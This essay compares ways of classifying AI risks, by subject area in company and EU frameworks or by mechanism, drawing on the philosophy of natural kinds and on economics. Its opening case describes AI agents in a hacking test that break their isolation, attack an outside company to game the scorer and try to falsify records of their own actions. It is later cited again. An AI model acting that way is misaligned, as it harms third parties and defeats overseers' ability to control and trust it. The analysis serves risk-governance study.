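# Classifying AI risks by mechanism or by subject area

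## How AI risks are sorted today

AI companies and the governments that regulate them keep lists of the severe harms that advanced AI models might cause, and they organise most of these lists by subject area. One entry covers cyberattacks, another covers biological and chemical weapons, and a third covers the manipulation of public opinion. Companies then attach tests and safeguards to each entry. The same risks can also be sorted by how the harm comes about: whether one party knows something decisive that another cannot check, whether anyone can undo the damage, and whether it grows faster than people can respond. An incident from July 2026 is a useful first example because two of the usual subject labels fit it about equally well.

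That month OpenAI ran a hacking test, ExploitGym, on tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Each agent had to break into target software and bring back a string of data as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent a team to OpenAI for six days and described what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, an outside company whose platform developers use to share AI models. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and they were looking for a general way to fool the automatic scorer. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer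 worked, rather than to steal answers. Agents joined in even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

"Cyber" fits because the harm was a break-in that required skill at exploiting software. "Loss of control", the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system, also fits. Nobody at OpenAI asked for the attack, and the agents got around their isolation and worked on hiding what they had done. This fit is partial, since the attack wound down within days, after many of the agents' runs ended. The label matters because companies guard against cyber risk largely by vetting customers and screening what outside users ask for, and no outside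 user asked for anything here. Filing the case under loss of control directs attention to containing and monitoring a company's own agents, which is closer to what went wrong, but it leaves out the hacking skill that made these agents dangerous to a third party.

### Hazards, harms, risks and thresholds

Safety engineers distinguish between harm, hazard and risk, which people use interchangeably in ordinary speech. A harm is actual damage, such as to people or property. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a model capability. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. In its simplest form, it is an expected value, R = Σ pᵢsᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and sᵢ is its severity. In the July case, the hazard was the agents' ability to exploit software combined with their readiness to do so against targets nobody had given them, and the harm was the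 intrusion. In June, the risk was the chance of such an intrusion weighted by the damage it might do.

A large hazard can pose a small risk if the safeguards work. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff first assess a model's "inherent" risk without safeguards, then the "residual" risk that remains with them.

A domain label is a risk category named after its subject area, such as cyber, biological or persuasion. A capability threshold is a level of model ability in a risk category at which a company's framework requires specified safeguards. Google DeepMind sets its main thresholds by identifying the foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then determining the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of them. So there is some causal reasoning inside each category, even though the categories have domain labels.

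Evaluations show only approximately whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet new AI laws, says that a weak result on some tests can help rule this out, but a strong result does not establish that the model has reached the threshold. OpenAI has therefore treated some models as having reached a threshold only because it could not rule this out.

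### The category lists

OpenAI's first list, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, had four "tracked risk categories": cybersecurity, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats), persuasion, and model autonomy. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI dropped persuasion because it preferred to handle it by other means, and replaced general autonomy with a narrower concern about models improving AI. Each category has a High threshold and a Critical one above it.

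The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Every signatory with a sufficiently advanced model must assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Code also lists characteristics for identifying other risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, uses the same four risks, but OpenAI still calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its own practice. The company therefore has two lists, which cover the same models but are meant for different audiences. Only the *Frontier Governance Framework* list includes manipulation, and OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as exploratory and sets no tiers for it.

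The current version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, 3.1, dates from April 2026 and has four domains. Three concern misuse by people: CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation. The fourth combines machine-learning research and development with misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend. Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked" thresholds, which are lower than the "critical" ones and cover harms that would be significant but not severe. A model reaches the tracked threshold for stealth and situational awareness when it can discover enough about its setting, and evade basic oversight well enough, that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

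Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, looks rather different. It has four thresholds, and none of them is for cyber or for manipulation:

- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons.
- A model can stand in for the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop novel ones.
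- AI systems have enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge that they could plausibly carry out sabotage which irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.
- AI can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself.

For now the company assesses the last of these only for AI research. One way to meet this threshold is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly due in large part to automation. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. A company document dated the day before did not count its newest model as having met the threshold. Such a threshold measures how fast a whole field moves, so it fits oddly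 in a list of subject areas.

| List | Weapons | Cyber | Manipulation | Autonomy and control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | CBRN | Cybersecurity | Persuasion | Model autonomy |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical | Cybersecurity | None | AI self-improvement |
| EU Code, July 2025 | CBRN | Cyber offence | Harmful manipulation | Loss of control |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | CBRN | Cyber | Harmful manipulation | Machine-learning R&D and misalignment |
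| OpenAI, May 2026 (for regulators) | CBRN | Cyber offense | Harmful manipulation | Loss of control |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known and novel chemical and biological weapons | None | None | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated R&D |

The lists agree well on weapons but less well on the columns further to the right. The Hugging Face attack would fall in different columns depending on the list. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so the nearest entry is misaligned AI. Google DeepMind has a cyber domain but places it under misuse, which requires a "threat actor" using the model. No such person was involved in the attack, so it belongs under misalignment. OpenAI's 2025 list has no general entry for autonomy, so the attack would fall under cybersecurity. A commentary on that list, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that cyber is the only one of the three categories that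 triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's list for regulators would allow either label.

### Where the labels came from and what they decide

Most of these labels are older than the AI models. Military planners and arms-control diplomats grouped nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together decades ago, and separate treaties govern each. "Cyber" comes from computer security. The thresholds still use measures from these older fields. OpenAI compares a novel biological threat with the most dangerous class of agents on a list from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and its top cyber tier is based on "zero-day" exploits, which are attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker. It defines harmful manipulation partly through influence operations and election interference. The categories for self-improvement and loss of control have no comparable older field, and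 their thresholds are less settled. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. Anthropic split its threshold for automated AI research in two in March 2025, rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and clarified the threshold's wording again that April.

A risk category's inherited name can be broader than the work done under it. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, but OpenAI builds its safeguards in this category mainly against biological and chemical threats, on the grounds that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. OpenAI's 2025 list drops the radiological and nuclear part of the category.

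Companies and lawmakers also take some of their risk labels from each other. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks were a foundation for frontier AI rules in California, New York and the EU. OpenAI then wrote its second list to satisfy the Californian and European rules. Agreement between a company's list and a regulator's is therefore weak evidence that the categories are good.

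Once a label is on a list, it shapes which tests a company runs. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate parts for CBRN, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control, each with its own threat models and threshold assessment. The heading "loss of control" matches the EU Code rather than Google DeepMind's own name for the domain. Anthropic also tests for cyber ability, though it has no formal threshold for it. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model, reports cyber results separately from the evaluations under the scaling policy.

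Developers also choose safeguards by risk category, and sometimes divide products the same way. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations apply for Mythos through one of two verification programs, one for the life sciences and one for cybersecurity. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans filters that screen conversations, exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for people who report ways around the filters. For automated research, its plans include comprehensive logs of AI development inside the company, which AI systems search for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. For manipulation, OpenAI favours monitoring after release over testing beforehand.

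The labels also influence whose expertise a company seeks. Anthropic has internal subject-matter experts draft its risk reports, and it may divide the outside review of a report among reviewers by subject. It makes sense for a biologist to review the biology, but a hazard that spans two subjects may then have no single reviewer who knows both.

In practice, evidence about one category of risk can change the estimate for another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Someone had to judge that these disclosures were relevant to misalignment, because the categories do not link the two.

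### Two taxonomies for the same risks

The company lists are short because they cover only the most severe harms. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database begun by Peter Slattery and colleagues in 2024, is far broader and holds 1,725 risks extracted from 74 existing frameworks. It is useful here because it sorts every entry twice.

Their domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. Their causal taxonomy classifies each risk, regardless of subject, by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it arises before or after the AI's deployment. Each of these three factors also has an "other" code for risks that the source describes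 ambiguously.

The 2024 edition held 777 risks from 43 frameworks. Its coders attributed 51% of the risks to AI systems and 34% to humans. They coded 35% as intentional and 37% as unintentional, and placed 65% after deployment and 10% before it. In the domain taxonomy, AI system safety was the most widely covered subject, appearing in 76% of the source documents, while human-computer interaction appeared in 41%.

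These figures describe what people have written about AI risk. A risk that ten frameworks mention counts for more than one that a single framework mentions, whatever its probability or severity, so the 65% is not a forecast that most harm will come after deployment. More than a quarter of the risks had no clear code for intent and were grouped as "other", which suggests that many frameworks name a danger without specifying how it would arise.

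The causal taxonomy is also coarse. In the Hugging Face attack, the entity is clearly the AI, and "intentional" seems right because the agents were pursuing a goal. Timing is harder to code, because OpenAI ran the agents inside a test and one of the models was internal, yet the attack harmed an outside company. Even if all three codes were settled, they would show only who acted, whether on purpose, and roughly when, not how 1,200 supposedly isolated agents came to cooperate or which safeguard would have stopped them. The domain taxonomy doesn't identify that safeguard either, since the case could fall under security, misuse or AI system safety.

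Companies already need this kind of information when they decide how much protection a model requires. Google DeepMind recommends the same level of security against theft for models that reach its CBRN, cyber and manipulation thresholds. It gives different reasons for each, and few of them depend on the subject itself. Defences against some CBRN threats are hard to build. Automated defence and social adaptation could reduce the harm from a wave of cyberattacks. Harm from manipulation would build up more slowly, and society has ways to resist it. Someone who knew these facts about a hazard but not its label could perhaps reach much the same recommendation. Would grouping hazards by such features predict how bad they will be, and what will stop them, more accurately than subject labels do?

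## What it means to group risks by mechanism

Google DeepMind's reasons for its security recommendations mix two kinds of fact. One is that society has ways of resisting manipulation, which bears on how the harm comes about and what could interrupt it. The other is that the harm builds up slowly, which describes only its pace, and very different processes can share a pace. A proposal to sort hazards by "what they share underneath" could refer to either kind. The philosophical argument for sorting them this way concerns how harm comes about, so it needs a definition of mechanism that excludes pace and similar properties.

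### Five descriptions of one fraud

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from some starting conditions to an end point. The entities are the parts, and the activities are what the parts do. Organisation covers where the parts are and the order, rate and duration of their activities. In one of their examples, a nerve cell signals another by releasing molecules that drift across a gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its electrical charge. When such a process is drawn as A → B → C, the arrows stand for the activities that explain how each stage leads to the next. An explanation that omits one of these activities is incomplete, even if it describes A and C in detail.

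In an invented example of fraud, a gang has stolen the records of a bank's customers. An AI model uses the records to write to each customer, posing as the bank's security team, and answers questions until some customers believe their accounts are under attack. Those customers move their savings to a "safe" account, which belongs to the gang. The gang then passes the money through other accounts until the bank cannot recover it. The starting conditions include the stolen records, customers who cannot easily tell the bank's messages from imitations, and payments that go through immediately.

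| Description | What it is for this fraud |
|---|---|
| Domain label | Harmful manipulation, or cyber because of the stolen records |
| Type of harm | Financial loss to the bank's customers |
| Causal factor | Intentional; people using an AI model; after deployment |
| Risk attribute | Over within an hour; hard to reverse once the money has moved on |
| Mechanism | Stolen records make a false message credible, the customer cannot cheaply check it and authorises a payment, and the gang moves the money out of reach |

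A type of harm is a consequence, and many processes can lead to it. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) therefore keep harms and causes in separate taxonomies in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*. They criticise the MIT repository for blurring the two, since one of its domains, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", can also be a cause. This fraud could still go in several places in their own list of harms, which gives fraud as an example of deception, lists economic harm alongside deception, and has criminal activities in a different branch.

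A causal factor, such as intent, is one feature of how a harm arises. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort AI risks by what is primarily responsible: people who misuse a system, a system that pursues the wrong goals, or the way many systems interact with society. The fraud is misuse, which narrows the choice of safeguards somewhat. For intentional misuse, Gipiškis and colleagues suggest usage policies and identity checks on customers. But a gang that runs a downloaded model on its own computers does not go through those checks, and "misuse" covers a bioweapon plot as well as a bank fraud.

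A risk attribute is a property of a risk, such as its speed or reversibility, that does not by itself show how the harm happens. Ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, can be as fast and as hard to reverse as a fraud in which a message persuades a customer to send money to a stranger. Good backups defeat much ransomware, but they do nothing for the defrauded customer. Responders can judge from a risk's speed how much time they have, but they need to know the mechanism to decide which step to interrupt. Information asymmetry is harder to classify as an attribute or a mechanism, because the customer's inability to check the message is a starting condition of the fraud's mechanism but only part of it.

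The fraud fits the definition of a mechanism only roughly. Machamer and colleagues wrote about molecular biology and neurobiology, and left open whether their account extends to social mechanisms. They expect a mechanism to work the same way, always or for the most part, under the same conditions. Most customers would ignore the gang's message, so the fraud is regular only across the whole campaign, when enough messages reliably produce some victims. Unlike molecules, criminals also change their methods when someone blocks a step.

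### Why a shared cause lets findings carry over

Sorting risks by mechanism is useful only if what people learn from one case applies to others in the group. Philosophers discuss such groups as natural kinds, whose members share properties for a common reason. Gold is the usual example. A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample can rely on the result for other pure samples, because they have the same atomic structure. De Canson, in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, contrasts natural kinds with weeds, which are any plants that people would rather not have. A gardener who finds that one weed dies in the shade has no reason to expect the same of other weeds.

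Wide agreement on a category does not make it a natural kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* points out that people may converge on a grouping because it exists in the world or because human minds find it noticeable. AI companies may have arrived at the same weapons categories for either reason, or by copying.

Gold has a single defining property, its atomic number. Most groupings outside physics and chemistry have no such property, and the philosopher Richard Boyd developed the idea of a homeostatic property cluster to account for them. In such a cluster, an underlying mechanism makes a set of properties tend to occur together, though no one of them is essential. Horses, for example, share dozens of traits because they inherit them from other horses, but a horse with three legs is still a horse. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory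 without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, explain that Boyd wanted to answer the worry that people, and not nature, hold fuzzy groupings together.

De Canson applies Boyd's idea to multiple sclerosis. In this disease, immune cells destroy the sheath around nerve fibres, leaving scars that impair signals. That one process explains why scarring on the optic nerve causes loss of vision, why the scars show up on brain scans, why drugs that dampen the immune system help many patients, and why disability grows as the damage spreads. A doctor who recognises the disease from a scan therefore has reason to expect that the patient will respond to certain drugs, even if the patient has never taken them.

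A little probability makes the reasoning explicit. Let M be a mechanism, E the evidence already gathered about a new case, and F a further finding, such as that a given safeguard works. If E bears on F only by indicating whether M is present, then

P(F | E) = P(F | M) · P(M | E) + P(F | not M) · P(not M | E).

As a hypothetical example, suppose a safeguard works in 80% of cases that have the mechanism and 10% of cases that do not. An analyst who is 90% sure that a new case has the mechanism should estimate a 73% chance that the safeguard will work. An analyst who is only 50% sure should estimate 45%. A mechanism category can fail either because the mechanism has little bearing on whether the safeguard works or because nobody can tell which cases have the mechanism.

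### The argument

The case for sorting AI hazards by mechanism then runs as follows:

1. A good risk category lets findings about some of its members carry over to others.
2. A shared mechanism is what makes findings carry over.
3. Hazards under one domain label often differ in mechanism, while hazards under different domain labels often share one.
4. People can reliably identify a hazard's mechanism in advance, before any harm.

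Therefore, mechanism categories predict how severe hazards will be, and what will stop them, better than domain labels do.

Not everyone needs to accept the standard in Premise 1 as the only one. A company may also want categories that help it decide which expert to call, and those can be useful without supporting any forecast. The argument works only if Premise 2 is read strongly, because mechanism categories would have no advantage if findings carried over just as well for some unrelated reason.

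Examples for premise 3 are easy to find. An attack on an unpatched server and an email that tricks an employee into revealing a password both count as cyber, but a software patch stops only the attack on the server. Conversely, risks in different subject areas can share a defence. The bank fraud would usually go under manipulation, and the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which AI agents worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, would usually go under loss of control. In both, someone relies on information from a channel that the deceiver can tamper with, so an independent channel helps. A customer can ring the number printed on their bank card, and a company can keep logs that its agents cannot alter. However, a pair of examples does not establish the "often" in premise 3, which is a claim about how hazards are actually distributed.

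Grey and Segerie suggest a much broader common mechanism. They observe that in misuse involving biology, hacking and weapons, AI removes bottlenecks, so that one motivated person might do what once took teams of experts and large resources. This may well be true, but it points to few safeguards that would work in all three areas. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA restores a bottleneck for someone making a pathogen but does nothing about malware.

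The conclusion also contains two predictions, one about which safeguards will work and one about how severe the harm will be, and the premises support the first better than the second. An analyst who knows the steps of the fraud knows roughly where to interrupt it. But the same steps could reach fifty customers or five million, and the total loss depends on how many customers are reached and how much money each one has. An analyst could therefore accept the argument for choosing safeguards and still prefer to forecast severity from risk attributes, such as speed.

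### Craver's objection

Carl Craver, one of the three philosophers who proposed the definition of mechanism above, later raised the best-known difficulty with using mechanisms to define kinds. His *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) argues that convention enters "partly but ineliminably" into deciding which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins.

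Research on memory shows why it is hard to decide when two mechanisms count as the same. Neuroscientists once treated memory as a single thing. Then studies of people with brain damage indicated that memory for facts and events depends on different brain structures from memory for skills. Researchers split the category, seemingly following the rule that two underlying mechanisms make two kinds. Craver (2004) used this example in *Dissociable realization and kind splitting* to explore the rule's limits. No two brains are exactly alike, so a researcher who applied the rule strictly would need a separate kind of memory for each person. Sullivan, in *Long-term potentiation*, quotes Craver on the resulting dilemma. A very abstract description can hide real sub-kinds, while a maximally detailed one "threatens to make each particular mechanism a kind unto itself".

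The same thing happens with fraud, which includes other schemes besides the false bank message. In one, an AI model clones the voice of a victim's daughter to make it seem that she is in trouble and needs money immediately. In another, an AI companion chats with a lonely person for months before suggesting an investment.

Described broadly, all three schemes use the same mechanism. An AI system wins someone's trust with claims that the person cannot easily check, and the person sends money. This description is useful to a bank because holding large payments to new recipients for a day gives it a chance to stop each scheme, so what it learns from one could carry over to the others.

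The group can be divided further. Victims can expose the first two schemes by calling the real bank or the real daughter. The companion doesn't imitate anyone they could call, so a charity that teaches people to call back would put it in a separate category. A company that protects customer data would also separate the first two schemes, because the bank message requires stolen records and the cloned voice requires a recording. The frauds alone don't determine whether there are one, two or three mechanisms.

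Grouping risks by mechanism was supposed to settle disputes over domain labels, but those disputes can also return when investigators disagree about where a mechanism begins. An investigator who starts the bank fraud with the theft of the records may well call it cyber, because the first step is a break-in, while one who starts with the first message would call it manipulation.

A third difficulty is that causes and clusters do not always match one to one. Onishi and Serpico illustrate this with infections. People can acquire HIV by different routes and develop the same disease, whereas syphilis can produce different sets of symptoms depending on the context. Someone working on prevention has reason to group HIV cases by route, and someone treating patients by what the virus does in the body. As with syphilis, one set of stolen bank records could have different effects, such as fraud, blackmail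 or identity theft.

### What the replies save

De Canson accepts that purposes affect how finely people divide diseases, but denies that this makes the divisions arbitrary. In one form of multiple sclerosis, the body partly repairs the damaged sheaths between attacks, while in another it never does. Doctors treat these as one disease in some contexts and as two in others, and de Canson sees no need for a single answer. The narrower categories fall within the broader one. But no purpose could make multiple sclerosis and heart disease a single disease, because no single mechanism underlies those two and nothing else. By the same reasoning, an analyst may count one, two or three mechanisms among the frauds, but cannot put the AI companion in a mechanism category with a self-driving car that fails to see a pedestrian.

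This protects premise 2, because even if people choose the level of detail, whether cases share a mechanism still constrains which findings carry over. It works less well for deciding where a mechanism starts and ends. The bank fraud falls in the same group as blackmail if the mechanism starts with stolen records, but in the same group as the cloned voice if it starts with the message, and neither group contains the other. De Canson leaves the question of which parts belong to a mechanism to a separate philosophical literature, where there is no agreed theory.

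The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi tries to avoid the objection by defining kinds by networks of causes instead of mechanisms. He draws these networks as graphs with arrows from causes to effects, and a natural kind is a highly connected point in the graph. Onishi and Serpico show that the analyst still has to make the same choices. Suppose a property Q₁ produces an effect whenever either Q₂ or Q₃ is also present. The analyst can draw this as one point or as two, one for each pairing, and so count either one kind or two. In the fraud example, Q₁ might be a customer who can make instant payments, Q₂ a message based on stolen records and Q₃ a cloned voice. Khalidi's account extends premise 2 to causes that are not strictly mechanisms, but it does not solve Craver's problem.

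Matthew Slater, another philosopher of science, drops the requirement for an underlying cause. He holds that properties form a natural kind if they cluster stably enough that finding some of them is a good sign of the rest, whatever the reason. This saves premise 1 by giving up premise 2, and it would suit a defender of domain labels well. If biological hazards reliably resemble each other in the ways that matter, the defender can justify the label without explaining the resemblance.

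Onishi and Serpico reply that a stable cluster of known properties gives no reason to expect the members to share an unknown one. They use the example of the planthopper, an insect whose young have tiny gears on their hind legs that synchronise the jump. Biologists who found the gears in one young planthopper could reasonably expect them in others, because such a complex feature must have some developmental or evolutionary cause. Slater's account cannot justify that inference. This matters for AI because companies assessing a new model often ask about properties that nobody has yet observed. Slater's position is harder to dismiss for familiar hazards with a long record.

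Pluralists accept Craver's point and deny that it is damaging. John Dupré, a philosopher of biology, calls his view promiscuous realism, on which there are many legitimate ways to sort the same things. These ways may cut across one another, and each can reflect real features of the world. The philosopher Robert A. Wilson quotes Dupré as holding that the best way to classify organisms depends on both the purposes of the classification and the peculiarities of the organisms. Onishi and Serpico reach a similar conclusion about natural kinds in general. People choose the purpose, but the world determines whether a grouping serves it. For example, the bank may want to know whether a one-day delay prevents losses, but whether its three-scheme category predicts this is a matter of fact.

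Pluralism therefore leaves premise 1 intact, provided that people judge a category by how well findings carry over for a stated purpose. Brigandt, in *How to philosophically tackle kinds without talking about natural kinds*, goes further by proposing to study every kind together with the aims it serves, since each general theory of natural kinds fits only some of them. But pluralism weakens the argument's conclusion, because there may be several good sets of mechanism categories, one for banks and another for model developers, and domain labels could be best for some other purpose. Craver's later work is compatible with this weaker conclusion. In *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?*, Kendler, Zachar and Craver (2011) recommend clusters of properties with underlying mechanisms as a useful framework for psychiatry if the field aims to tie disorders to their causes.

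None of these replies successfully defends premise 4. Craver's objection doesn't refute it either, since two analysts who share a purpose and a level of detail might agree on every case. Whether they would is an empirical question about reliability, meaning how consistently different people put the same case in the same category. De Canson's account allows a disease to be a natural kind while its mechanism is unknown. That is fine as metaphysics, but it doesn't help someone who has to classify a hazard before its mechanism is known.

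Sullivan's history of research on long-term potentiation is discouraging on this point. Long-term potentiation is a lasting increase in the strength of a connection between nerve cells, which scientists think underlies learning. Bliss and Lømo described it in 1973, and by 2004 researchers had published more than 6,000 papers on it and its mechanisms. Laboratories produced it with different patterns of electrical stimulation and generally assumed they were studying the same phenomenon. Yet Sullivan found that one chain of enzymes responded differently to different patterns. It was therefore unclear whether the laboratories were studying one phenomenon or several, even though they could run the process repeatedly and intervene in it at will.

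AI developers usually have less evidence. They can test whether a model writes a convincing fake message from the bank, but the later steps depend on customers, banks and criminals they do not control, and they want the answer before anyone loses money. They could remove one source of disagreement by writing down the purpose, the start and end points and the level of detail before anyone sorts a case. They would still have to find out whether harm actually occurs through the mechanism they wrote down.

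## Information asymmetry, irreversibility and speed

AI hazards could be grouped by underlying features they share, such as information asymmetry, irreversibility and speed. Each of these features cuts across subject areas. For example, a computer worm, a pathogen and a false rumour can all spread faster than people respond. But a useful grouping also needs a definition that two analysts would apply the same way, and similar countermeasures should work against the hazards in it.

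### Information asymmetry

Information asymmetry is a situation in which one party knows something that would change what another party does, but the other party doesn't know it and can't easily check it. What counts as "easily" depends on the stakes. Suppose a bank customer who normally follows the bank's instructions believes that a fraction f of the messages are fake. Obeying a fake message would lose the customer L, and checking a message takes time and trouble that the customer values at c. Checking is worthwhile only if c < fL. If one message in a thousand is fake and £2,000 is at stake, fL is £2, and few people would wait on hold for half an hour to avoid an expected loss of £2. A fraudster can therefore rely on most customers not checking, even though they could discover the truth.

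Economists distinguish between hidden quality and hidden action. The classic study of hidden quality, *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), considers used cars, where sellers know which cars are defective ("lemons") and buyers don't. It showed that this alone can destroy a market. In one version of the model, the quality of the cars, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at x and buyers value it at 1.5x, so both sides could gain from every sale. At a price p, however, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore p/2, which is worth 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer. That is less than the price, however low the price is, so nobody buys. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest trade it drives out as well as the cheated buyers' losses. The bank fraud could have a similar effect if customers began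 to ignore the bank's genuine warnings.

Hidden action arises when one party can affect the outcome through actions the other cannot observe. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) illustrates this with card fraud. American banks generally had to refund a disputed payment unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks mostly got away with insisting that their cash machines were secure. These British banks spent more on security than American banks and still suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously and became careless.

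Both forms occur in each of the usual subject areas:

- **Cyber:** Most buyers cannot tell secure software from insecure software, so developers earn little by making theirs secure.
- **Biology:** A company that makes synthetic DNA can read the sequence a customer orders, but it cannot easily check what the customer intends to do with it.
- **Persuasion:** A worker on an IT help desk cannot easily tell whether a caller who has "forgotten" a password is really an employee. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports that voice phishing, in which attackers talk their way in like this, began 11% of the intrusions that Google's Mandiant investigators saw in 2025. Email phishing had fallen to 6%.

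The countermeasure is to make checking easier or deception less profitable. Akerlof lists guarantees, licences, and brand names, which let disappointed customers retaliate by shopping elsewhere. For hidden action, Anderson and Moore endorse the legal principle that whoever can best manage a risk should be liable for it. A DNA company could apply the same thinking by asking a licensed laboratory to vouch for each customer.

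Findings about hidden quality have carried over from one subject to another, as the argument for mechanism categories predicts. Akerlof applied his lemons model of the used-car market to health insurance, where rising premiums drive away healthy customers and leave insurers with the sickest. Several organisations later began to certify websites as trustworthy. By the same reasoning, dishonest sites had the most to gain from buying a certificate. Anderson and Moore cite a study by Benjamin Edelman, which found that about 3% of websites were malicious, compared with about 8% of those certified by one large vendor. The model therefore gave a good reason to distrust this computer security safeguard, though it could not have predicted the 8% figure.

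Information asymmetry requires that somebody knows the hidden fact. Anderson and Moore note that software vendors often don't know how secure their own products are. A guarantee can still determine who pays, but it can't reveal information that nobody has. AI developers are often in the same position with a new model, and they need better tests.

### When closing the gap causes the harm

Ignorance sometimes protects people. Everyone is safer because few people know how to make a biological weapon. An AI model that let novices do what only experts could do before would be dangerous because it would narrow the knowledge gap between them. Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons is based on this hazard, so it is a serious problem if the information asymmetry category cannot include it.

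Another asymmetry remains, because the novice knows what they are planning and the model's developer does not. This explains why identity checks on users can help. But the novice's plans were just as well hidden before the model existed, and the model changed the novice's ability to carry them out.

The same problem is easier to observe in cybersecurity. When a software company releases a patch, it tells users that a flaw exists, but it also lets attackers find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes an AI framework built to do this. Attackers may not even need the patch. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch was available, when the developer knew only roughly what the flaw was about. Maintainers of open-source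 software usually keep a new flaw quiet until they have a fix, which relies on defenders temporarily knowing more than attackers. If a rumour is enough to find the flaw, that advantage may not last long enough to be useful.

In the early 2000s, security researchers were already arguing about whether to publish software flaws. In Anderson and Moore's account, Eric Rescorla argued against disclosure and frequent patching unless other people were likely to find the same flaws anyway. Andy Ozment then found that this kind of rediscovery was likely in the operating system FreeBSD. Arora and colleagues found that disclosure made vendors fix flaws faster and that attacks increased, although the number of reported flaws declined over time. On balance these results favoured disclosure. They may not hold now, because they date from a period when turning a patch into an attack took a skilled person's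 time.

Information asymmetry therefore needs to be split into at least two categories. In the first, people are exposed to harm because they lack information, and informing them helps. The second covers information that would help a would-be attacker harm others, which should be kept from the attacker. An analyst who says only that a hazard "involves information asymmetry" has not specified whether to share information or withhold it.

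### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

Irreversibility is the degree to which a harm cannot be undone at a feasible cost and in a useful time. It does not start a harm by itself, but it matters because people often learn that a decision was a mistake only after making it, and they cannot correct an irreversible harm.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out what this implies for decisions. In their example, officials must decide whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging, without yet knowing how the benefits will compare. If they preserve the forest, they can still log it later, but they can't restore it once it is logged. It is therefore worth giving up some immediate benefit to wait and learn more. The value of being able to choose after learning more is called option value.

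Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the formula. Let θ be the unknown fact, B(1, θ) the later benefit if the project goes ahead, and B(0, θ) the later benefit if it does not. Then

option value = E[max{B(1, θ), B(0, θ)}] − max{E[B(1, θ)], E[B(0, θ)]}.

The term before the minus sign is the outcome decision-makers can expect if they learn θ and then choose, and the term after it is the outcome they can expect if they choose now, based only on averages. The difference is never negative, since people who learn θ can ignore it. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so a decision-maker who cares only about the average outcome still has reason to wait.

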